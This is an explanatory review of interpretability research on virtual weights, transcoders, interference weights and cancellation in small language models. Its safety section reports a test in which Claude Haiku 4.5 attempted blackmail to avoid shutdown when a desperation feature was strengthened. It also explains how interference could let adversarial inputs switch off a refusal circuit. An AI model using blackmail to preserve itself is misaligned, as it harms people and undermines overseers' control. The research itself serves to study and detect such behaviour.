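The network in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has no normalisation, so every route is a fixed product of matrices. The paper divides the MLP layer into features and writes out all these products, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Most transformers have normalisation, and many of their routes also pass through attention heads and MLP layers.

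### What an attention head copies, and from where

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two circuits. The QK circuit (query and key) determines which tokens the head attends to, meaning which ones it takes information from. The OV circuit (output and value) determines what it copies from them. If x is the residual stream at the current token and y is the stream at an earlier one, then

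score = x · (W_QK y)

contribution to the current token = p × (W_OV y)

Here p is the proportion that the head takes from the earlier token. Both matrices are fixed after training. To find p, the head computes a score for every available token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1.

Suppose the OV circuit connects a feature at the earlier token to a feature at the current one with a strength of 3, and p is the proportion of attention the current token gives to the earlier one. Each unit of the earlier feature then adds 1.5 to the current feature if p is 0.5, but only 0.03 if p is 0.01. Adding a word elsewhere in the text can cause this drop, because a high attention score for one token lowers the proportions of all the others. The OV weights give the strength of 3, but finding p requires the whole text.

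Studying the two circuits separately can still be informative. Elhage and colleagues examined small models with one attention layer and no MLP layers, whose circuits can both be written out as tables of tokens. These tables explain why a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit determines how much the head attends to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the same continuations whether the current word is "in" or "at".

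They also looked for heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. They summarised each OV table by its eigenvalues, which are positive when groups of tokens raise their own scores on balance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree. A table whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it copies, so the measure does not prove that a head copies.

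In models with two attention layers, an earlier head can influence a later one by changing where it attends. Induction heads work this way. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later another "Mr", an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and copies it, making it more likely to come next. It can find "Dursley" because a head in the previous layer has marked each token with information about the token before it, in this case "Mr". A researcher who multiplied only the OV matrices would miss the earlier head's role, because that information affects the induction head's attention scores and is not part of what it copies.

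It is also easy to make mistakes when calculating such connections. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of heads interacts by comparing the size of the relevant matrix product with the sizes of its factors. They later found that a bug had made their software compute a different product. In the corrected results, the previous-token head was still important, but two of the induction heads also relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

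Researchers usually freeze attention and normalisation, holding the attention proportions and the scales at the values they had on one text. Every route that does not pass through an MLP layer is then linear, so researchers can add up its contributions exactly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Circuit Tracing* to draw graphs of how a model arrives at its answer to one prompt. In one example, the model was given the "N" and had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph traced "DAG" to the other three words and showed little influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affected where the model attended, which their method does not explain.

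### Transcoders

MLP layers are a bigger obstacle, because a feature that enters one can affect a feature that leaves it through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear response. Sparse autoencoders do not solve this, because the connection between features before and after the layer still depends on how the neurons respond to each input.

In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), an experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment would not show whether English surnames also activate it, or whether Polish surnames fail to activate it in some other texts.

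Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to produce nearly the same output while using only a few of its units at a time. These units serve as the features. For an input x, the transcoder computes

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature activations. Each feature has an encoder (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder (a column of W_dec), which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's output, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

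If the model has a transcoder at each of two layers, the direct contribution of a source feature to a later target feature at the same token is

attribution = source activation × (source decoder · target encoder)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, but researchers have to run the model to find the source activation. If the dot product is 0.5, the source contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. For a route through an attention head, the formula also includes the proportion p and the head's OV matrix.

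The same idea connects features to tokens. The dot product of a feature's encoder with the model's vector for each token shows which tokens would activate the feature most through the direct route. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mostly Eastern European.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this approach by trying to work out what features detected from the weights and from activations on texts they could not see. One feature received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it detected semicolons in academic citations. The texts confirmed this. In a stricter version of the test, they also avoided using the activations of features in the earliest layer, which can reveal individual words.

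They then examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. By running the model, they found that features for two-digit numbers influenced the important features in a late MLP layer through one attention head. The weights matched this finding, since two-digit numbers were among the tokens with the strongest connections through that head, even though they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

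These results cover individual features and one task, and they describe the weights of a transcoder, which only approximates the original layer. A handful of transcoder features reproduced most, but not all, of the model's performance on the year task. Ameisen and colleagues trained a variant whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest version, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For the graph of a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. The two models could still reach the same output in different ways, so the researchers also alter features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations.

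Some evidence suggests that transcoders stay close to the original weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features resembled neurons of the original layer, and others were close to combinations of a few neurons. For example, two features separated the different meanings of a single neuron, and four neurons were enough to approximate the decoder of each feature.

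### Describing features from their weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this kind of analysis. Most automated methods collect texts that activate a feature and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Their method, WeightLens, uses transcoder weights instead. It relies on two assumptions:

- A connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the other connections to the same feature.
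- If the weights strongly link a token to a feature, and the link reflects what the feature does, then that token should activate the feature in any context, or with no context at all.

WeightLens starts with the connection between the feature's encoder and each token in the vocabulary. It keeps tokens whose connection is at least 4 standard deviations from the average in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It then selects features in earlier layers the same way, with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe them to the list. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that do not activate the feature.

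WeightLens needs this last step because unusually strong connections also arise by chance. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the connection strengths followed a bell curve, about 22 features in each earlier layer would exceed a threshold of 3 even if none of them mattered. For example, one Gemma feature responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, yet a feature for questions and FAQ pages is among its strongest connections. Running the model removed such unrelated candidates. WeightLens therefore relies on running the model as well as on its weights, although it needs no dataset of texts.

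Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model as a judge to score the descriptions on four properties, each from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. MaxAct* and Neuronpedia are sets of descriptions based on activating texts.

| Property | WeightLens | MaxAct* | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
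| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on texts that match the description | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Purity: the feature is active only on texts that match | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness: altering the feature changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens is good at finding tokens that activate a feature, but its lower purity suggests that it often misses other causes. The faithfulness scores are close to zero for all three methods. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the model, which means that altering one feature rarely has a large effect. Whatever the reason, a correct description of what activates a feature did not allow anyone to predict how altering it would change the output.

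*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses weights to predict how a sparse autoencoder's feature interacts with other parts of the model, then ablates selected parts to check the prediction. WeightLens would need changes to work on sparse autoencoders.

### Features that depend on context

WeightLens produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond to a word only in a particular context. Methods based on activating texts also did poorly on the features that WeightLens could not describe, so some of these features may be hard to describe.

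The single-token check can remove real causes along with accidental ones. One Gemma feature responds to Python code that draws graphs. WeightLens found a strong and plausible connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates the graph feature on its own. The word "receptor" does, and texts containing it confirm that it is a real cause. The final description therefore included "receptor" but left out the feature's more obvious role. The researchers could not tell whether the connection to plotting mattered without running the model on longer texts.

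Connections to individual tokens can also be misleading when the feature is simple. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all", but the tokens most strongly connected to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. WeightLens identified the right word through a feature in layer 18, which is strongly connected to "all", "All" and "ALL" and to the later feature. On the prompt "The team completed all", the two routes contributed similar amounts, 8.91 from the word "all" itself and 8.03 from the layer 18 feature. The figure for the word includes routes through attention heads, which may be why the direct weights did not reveal the word's contribution.

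Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a companion method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It runs the model on texts that activate a feature, then uses the attribution formulas to find which earlier tokens contributed through attention. It hides the other words, groups the texts by the features and heads that contributed, and asks a language model to describe each group. The method showed that one Gemma feature responds to things already mentioned in the text. The feature had appeared to respond to a wide variety of nouns, but the tokens that contributed through attention included "the", "this", "former" and "latter".

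CircuitLens had an average clarity score of 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct*, when both used the same 2.3 billion tokens of text. CircuitLens did worse with a smaller dataset, so its descriptions depend on which texts it uses. Ameisen and colleagues accept a similar dependence in their measures ERA and TWERA, which adjust virtual weights using attributions averaged over a dataset.

CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effects on the words that the model generates next. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and it is hard to tell its purpose from this alone. It mainly helps the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes several words later. This analysis requires running the model forwards and backwards for each new word. For 15 words, that added about 12 hours of computing on one graphics processor for every 1,000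 features.

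## Large weights with no useful effect

One of the strongest connections that WeightLens found to a feature for insects on plants came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Connections like this cast doubt on the argument's third premise, that the network uses the connection on real inputs. Such interference weights either have no useful effect on the network's behaviour or make it worse. Better labels don't solve the problem, because correctly labelled features still write to and read from the same residual stream.

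### How shared dimensions create connections

Take the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose that the network only has to pass each feature through those two numbers and recover it on the other side. This requires three connections, one from each feature to itself. But the virtual weight between any two features is the dot product of their directions, so the network has nine:

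| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the weights of 1 are useful. The six weights of −0.5 connect unrelated features. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, would be lower if these weights were zero. No choice of directions makes them all zero, because at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other.

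Training can only limit the errors that unwanted weights cause. The ReLU discards negative readings, and a negative bias discards small positive ones. If features are rarely active together, the remaining errors increase the loss less than dropping a feature would, so the unwanted weights stay.

The problem grows with the number of features. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, there are 9,900 connections between different features. If every direction has length 1, the squares of all 10,000 virtual weights must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. (The matrix of virtual weights has at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues, which must add up to 100.) The 100 intended weights contribute 100 to that total, so the squares of the other 9,900 must add up to at least 400, which means their typical size is at least 0.2. Training can change which pairs of features interfere, but it can't bring the total below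 this minimum without shortening some of the directions, which weakens those features.

### A toy model with a known answer

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues trained a network of this kind, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Each input x is a list of 100 feature strengths, and each feature is active 2% of the time. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

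The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used the same network to study how features fit into a small space. Olah and colleagues instead treat it as a very simple circuit in which each feature should activate only its own output. The correct connections are therefore known in advance, unlike those in a language model. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

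They propose two definitions of interference. One compares each observed weight with an ideal weight, roughly the one that the network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

The other definition of interference depends on the loss. A researcher sets one virtual weight to zero and measures the loss again. If the loss rises, the weight is useful; otherwise, it is interference. The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8. Compared with the ideal, the observed weight contains interference of −0.2. But setting the whole weight to zero would raise the loss, so it is useful under the second definition.

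Ideal weights are also difficult to recover from observed ones, because an observed weight isn't always the sum of the contributions from the circuits that share it. Suppose a network has to double two features, a and b, that never occur together, and it stores them in one number, h = a − b. The outputs max(0, 2h) and max(0, −2h) do this, so one weight of 2 serves both features. Adding up the two separate contributions would give a weight of 4.

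Olah and colleagues then trained a second network with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the sample of training examples. Connections that the task requires should appear in both networks, while those that exist only because two directions happen to overlap should vary from one network to the other. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree.

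In this small network, the useful weights are large enough to stand out. The researchers had seen a less convenient pattern in an earlier one-layer language model, where the useful and useless weights of one feature overlapped in size. To reproduce it, they trained a second kind of network to approximate

y = max(0, Ax + v)

where A connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs and the network has only 16 dimensions to do it with. A consists of eight separate blocks, and about a tenth of the entries in each block are nonzero. This makes roughly 205 real connections out of 16,384. In the trained network, real connections and interference overlapped in size, so no threshold separates them.

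Interference also depends on which features occur together. In another version, the features formed two sets of 100, and only one set was active on any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is expected because interference between features that never occur together does not raise the loss, so training does not reduce it. Some of the largest weights in a network may therefore connect the features that are least likely to occur together.

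### A useless connection in a language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 numbers, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code, then replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and a correction for its errors. The resulting 331 million virtual weights fall into six groups:

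| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| From tokens and positions to the scores for the next token | 21.0 million |
| The same, through the four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| From features to the scores for the next token | 16.8 million |
| From tokens and positions to features | 21.0 million |
| The same, through the four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Between pairs of tokens or positions, setting attention | 104.9 million |

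The main example is ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, as it appears in the capitalised titles of academic papers. The model has to add the final "E" after the token "IN". The direct route from the current token and its position favours " Mrs", the attention heads favour "ely", and the MLP layer favours "ATION", but "E" scores fairly well on all three.

The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", the ending of words such as "institutions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason for the weight to be large except that thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions. A mislabeled feature can't explain it, because the weight connects the two tokens directly, without passing through any feature.

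### Measuring effect and usefulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse, and helpfulness measures whether the weight makes them more accurate.

To calculate effectiveness, they take the amount that a weight adds to the score of each possible next token. They then compute the variance of these amounts, counting each token in proportion to its predicted probability, and average half of this variance over a large body of text. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the weight. (The technical name is a Fisher estimate, after the Fisher information matrix.) For a weight w that affects the score of only one token, the formula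 is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the predicted probability of the target token. Suppose that s is 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 then scores 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.031, more than 150 times as much. A large weight can thus have almost no effect if other routes have already made its target very unlikely.

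Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a researcher ablates the weight, as in the definition by effect on the loss. For a language model, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. If w affects the score of only one token, ablating it changes the loss at that position by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the target is the correct token

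log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) if it is not

When w is positive, the logarithm is negative, so a positive weight to a token that is never correct is always harmful, as with "utions".

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Suppose a weight adds sw = 2 to the score of its target token, and the model gives that token a probability of p = 0.001. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0009 wherever the target is wrong, and raises it by almost 2 wherever the target is right. The weight therefore helps on average if its target is right more than about once in 2,300 times. Testing whether a weight helps requires enough text to include these rare successes. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation for weights that do not target the scores directly, so they measured it for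 random samples of those weights, using a billion tokens.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and the correct "E" second. The other tokens near the top are also plausible endings in capital letters.

The largest weights are sometimes useful without further sorting. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the pieces of computer code that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as " European" and " fran". Ranking these weights by effectiveness or helpfulness produces almost the same list as ranking them by size. Someone who studied only this feature would wrongly conclude that large virtual weights are reliable.

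A third feature responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down the list without separating the rest cleanly, since some quite effective weights are harmful. (The weights into the line-break feature from the same model mislead for another reason, because two contributions cancel.)

Across the whole model, the least effective weights make almost no difference to the loss. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the range, and the most effective weights are all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size separates helpful from harmful weights less consistently, so a researcher can place some trust in a very effective weight but not in one that is merely large.

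### How many weights a researcher can discard

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a small network that people could read in full. Turner and colleagues tested this by removing the least effective weights first and measuring the loss on new text.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.0107 |
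| 15% | 50 million | 0.0702 |

These increases are small. Guessing at random among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32, and the trained model reaches 3.38. Removing 85% of the virtual weights loses only 1.4% of that improvement. Choosing the same number of weights to remove by their raw size does much more damage. The reduced model still has 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the original's number of parameters. With only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original's number of parameters, it performs far worse.

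A better measure might not reduce the number much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Tens of percent still counted as helpful when the researchers required the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Most of these weights help very little, so keeping 90% of the total benefit in the sample would require only 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million in the full model. Keeping 99% would require 13.6%.

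Those percentages depend on the assumption that the effects of removing single weights add up, which may be wrong. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) makes this objection to the 2025 toy study, which also ablated one weight at a time. Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength, and interference gives them weights of +0.3 and −0.3 to the same target. Removing either weight lets the other disturb the target, so both appear helpful, but removing both changes nothing. Some of the weights in the 47.6% may be helpful only because they cancel other weights in this way.

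Turner and colleagues attribute the number of weights that remain to the units used in the description rather than to interference. Suppose 100 tokens that end words all promote the same 100 tokens that begin new words. Listing these connections token by token takes 10,000 weights, all of them helpful. Treating each set of tokens as one unit would require only one connection. Nobody has yet found a set of units that simplifies the whole model in this way. Other researchers train networks to have few nonzero weights from the start.

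Virtual weights are products of the network's actual parameters, so changing one parameter changes many virtual weights. No edit to the original model would remove only the weight from "IN" to "utions". The pruning results therefore apply to an expanded copy of the network that researchers can use for analysis, not to the network itself.

### Cheaper estimates based on joint activity

These methods are impractical for large models. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible connections, and Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions. Researchers therefore use estimates that combine a virtual weight with a record of how often its two ends are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) comes from the transcoder work of Dunefsky and colleagues, and TWERA is a version that also takes account of how active the target is:

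ERA = w × average of (source activation, counted only where the target is active)

TWERA = w × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

In an invented example, a text has 1,000 tokens, and a source feature has an activation of 2 whenever it is active. The source has a weight of 3 to feature P and 0.5 to feature Q. P is active on ten tokens, usually with an activation of 1. The source is active on only one of those ten, and P's activation there is 0.1. Q is active on 50 tokens with an activation of 4, and the source is active on 40 of them.

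| | Source to P | Source to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 3 | 0.5 |
| ERA | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| TWERA | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Both estimates rank Q's connection first, although P's weight is six times as large. TWERA widens the gap because P is barely active on the one token it shares with the source. TWERA divides by the target's average activation, so a target doesn't score lower just because it is rarely active.

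The ranking depends on the dataset. If the source and P overlapped on ten tokens in another dataset of the same size, the ERA of P's connection would be 0.06, above Q's 0.04, even though the weights were the same. A connection that matters only in legal documents will look like interference to someone who measures it on computer code. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses a method that needs no dataset, so it doesn't have to choose one, but its predictions include any interference in the weights, which only the ablations can reveal.

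ERA and TWERA can also miss inhibition. Suppose that a target would have an activation of 3, but a source contributes −5 and turns it off. If this happens every time the source is active, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero even though the weight has an important effect. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues instead subtract the source's contribution and recompute the target. Here the target rises from 0 to 3, so the inhibition counts. They found that effectiveness otherwise agrees closely with ERA-type estimates, which take less computation.

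In the toy model with 128 features, Olah and colleagues tested how well raw weight size, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of joint activity identify the real connections. These measures looked much more promising when each useful weight counted in proportion to its effect on the loss than when all useful weights counted equally. *Matryoshka attribution* rebuilt this model but kept the first matrix fixed during training. It then tested a method that gives every weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights intact, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. This method recovered the real connections far better than any of the four measures. Removing the lowest-scoring weights brought the loss below that of the complete network, so the method had correctly identified harmful weights.

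That result seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' view that a better measure could improve little on theirs, but the two networks are very different. In the toy model, only about 1% of the possible connections are real, so a perfect filter could remove nearly everything. In the language model, almost half of the sampled weights helped at least slightly. A method that performs well on the toy model might therefore find more harmful weights in the language model without making it much easier to read.

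TWERA can also help predict the results of an intervention. Goel and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), describe two features that respond to text about the colour green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to red, and inhibiting the second had no effect. Ranking the connections by TWERA suggested an explanation, because it linked the first feature to later features for naming colours and the second to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

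They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular question. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, ranked the features by how likely each was to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the connections ranked by TWERA improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. The connections evidently contain useful information, but ten groups are a small test and the predictions were still often wrong.

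### Whether safety research can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues suggest that researchers who study whether an AI system is pursuing bad aims can probably ignore interference weights, or at least give them much less attention. These weights are a side effect of training and do not help to lower the model's loss. If a model had learned to deceive people, the weights responsible would presumably have lowered its loss. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced by this argument and ask others to scrutinise it, because analysing a whole network may be possible only if it is correct.

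Some evidence supports looking mainly at the useful connections. Anthropic used TWERA to compare several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. One feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others' connections related only to discussing it. In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, it normally recognised the test and refused. Of these features, only the first made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened.

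The main objection comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network makes a mistake. An attacker could use interference to produce them. Suppose that 49 features unrelated to some target each have a virtual weight of 0.2 to it. Ordinary inputs activate one or two of these features, and a negative bias cancels the effect. An attacker who raises all 49 activations by 0.05 adds 0.49 to the target, which may be enough to overcome the bias.

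*Toy Models of Superposition* found that networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks when they began to store features in superposition. The paper makes no strong claim about real networks, because adversarial examples have other good explanations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy model that also has 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied how often features were active, which changes the amount of superposition, and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Networks they trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the network trained without attacked inputs.

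The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, an image classifier, but could not measure or change its superposition. So they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute, assuming that features are harder to separate when they overlap more. The error was lower for versions of ResNet18 that resist attacks. Strongly attacked images also activated about 351 features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary images. Both results fit the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

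Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. In a simple linear classifier, they showed that the most efficient change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W compresses the input into a few dimensions, and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to detect the two classes. The formula says how much to change every part of the input, including parts that are evidence for unrelated classes. A standard attack method, which had no access to the formula, found nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

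They also found that attacks designed for one network worked on another 98% of the time when the two arranged their features similarly, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements differed. Networks trained on similar data tended to develop similar arrangements. This makes comparing two seeds less useful, because if patterns in the data cause the same interference in both networks, a weight can appear in both and still serve no purpose. The interference did differ between networks in the 2025 toy model, but its features were independent of each other.

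Whether researchers can ignore interference therefore depends on which inputs they are making claims about. The pruning results suggest that leaving out most virtual weights reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary text, but the same filters may hide the connections that matter when people are trying to manipulate the model. ERA, TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are all averages over a chosen body of text, while an attacker looks for combinations of features that rarely or never occur in that text. A researcher could correctly describe the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and still have discarded the weights that let an unusual input switch that circuit off.

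## Parts that cancel or suppress a feature in normal operation

A connection can have correct labels at both ends, an accurate weight and regular use on real inputs, and still make no difference to what the network does. The fourth premise rules this out by assuming that no other part cancels A's contribution to B or undoes B's contribution afterwards. Philosophers of causation discuss the same problem using an example that Hesslow introduced in the 1970s. Contraceptive pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots), but they also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. If the two effects are equally large, women who take the pill develop thrombosis as often as women who don't.

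In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger distinguishes the pill's net effect from its effect along each path, the change that would follow if the pill acted through that path alone. A weight is like an effect along one path. Weinberger also argues that earlier philosophers were wrong to treat the example as an average over different groups of women, some harmed and some protected. Both paths can operate within one uniform group. Likewise, two contributions in a network may cancel on every input, not only on average.

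Researchers have found three forms of cancellation in trained networks. Suppose unit A adds (2, 1) to a residual stream of two numbers. Unit B and the score of one output token both depend on the first number, and unit D depends on the second.

| What another part does | What it adds | Stream afterwards | B or the token receives | D receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
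| Cancels A's input to B by a parallel route | (−2, 3) | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Erases A's output | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Opposes the token that A promotes | (−1.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The direct connection from A to B has a strength of 2 in every row. A parallel route removes A's influence on B, but D still receives a signal. Erasure removes all of A's output, so no later unit receives it. Opposition lowers the token's score, usually without reversing A's effect, and leaves the rest of A's output in place.

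### A line-break feature whose position inputs cancel

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a line-break feature that is an example of a parallel route. The feature's 50 strongest activations all occur in blocks of declarations in computer code, and it predicts more line breaks and whitespace, although its largest weights make it look like a position detector.

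The researchers compared position's direct contribution with its contribution through attention for every token in 271 texts, and found that the two cancel position by position. For each increase of 1 in the direct contribution, the contribution through attention fell by 0.993 on average, and a straight line accounted for 91.2% of its variance. The sum of the two never exceeded about 30% of the amount required to activate the feature.

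The remaining inputs are the current token and the earlier tokens that attention brings in. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", so attention gives the feature similar amounts of input in both cases. The direct weight from the current token differs, being weakly positive for a line break and strongly negative for other whitespace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature needs a total of 5 to become active and attention contributes 6. A line break adds 0.2, for a total of 6.2, and the feature becomes active. A space adds −4, for a total of 2, and the feature stays off.

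Attention supplies the evidence that the text is code, and inhibition restricts the feature to line breaks. A search for the largest positive weights would miss both. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts those from whitespace and line breaks at the top.

Cancellation among inputs also appears to be common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) traced what drives individual neurons in a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's design. About a dozen earlier parts were enough to reach 90% of a neuron's net input, but it took many thousands to reach 90% of the total when contributions were counted by absolute size, because most of the input cancels. For example, if the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative ones to −7, the net is 1 but the absolute total is 15.

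The cancellation is milder at the output. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour, so a list of the parts that promote a token leaves out most of what affects its score. Thousands of small, unrelated contributions would include many negative ones even without dedicated suppressors, so the figure doesn't imply that most of a model consists of them. Oskin attributes most of the opposing total to carrying information between layers and keeping it organised.

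### Heads that erase an earlier head's output

In gelu-4l, a four-layer language model whose residual stream has 512 numbers, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of the erasure that Elhage and colleagues had suspected. They tracked how much of a head's output b remained in the stream a at each later point:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

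The ratio is 1 if the stream contains the output in full and 0 if it contains nothing in that direction. For the head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero), the ratio stayed close to 1 through layer 1 and then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they removed 90.7% of its output in the median case.

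To test whether the six heads would write in that direction regardless of L0H2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the information the heads copy. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure is a response to L0H2's output.

Erasure causes problems for direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a part's output by the model's output weights to find how much it adds to each token's score. The method measures only the direct effect and ignores every part that acts in between. Janiak and colleagues used it to calculate how much L0H2 and the erasing heads each added to the gap between the scores of the model's two most likely tokens, at each position in 30 texts. For each unit that L0H2 appeared to add, the portion of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2 removed 0.61 on average (correlation −0.702).

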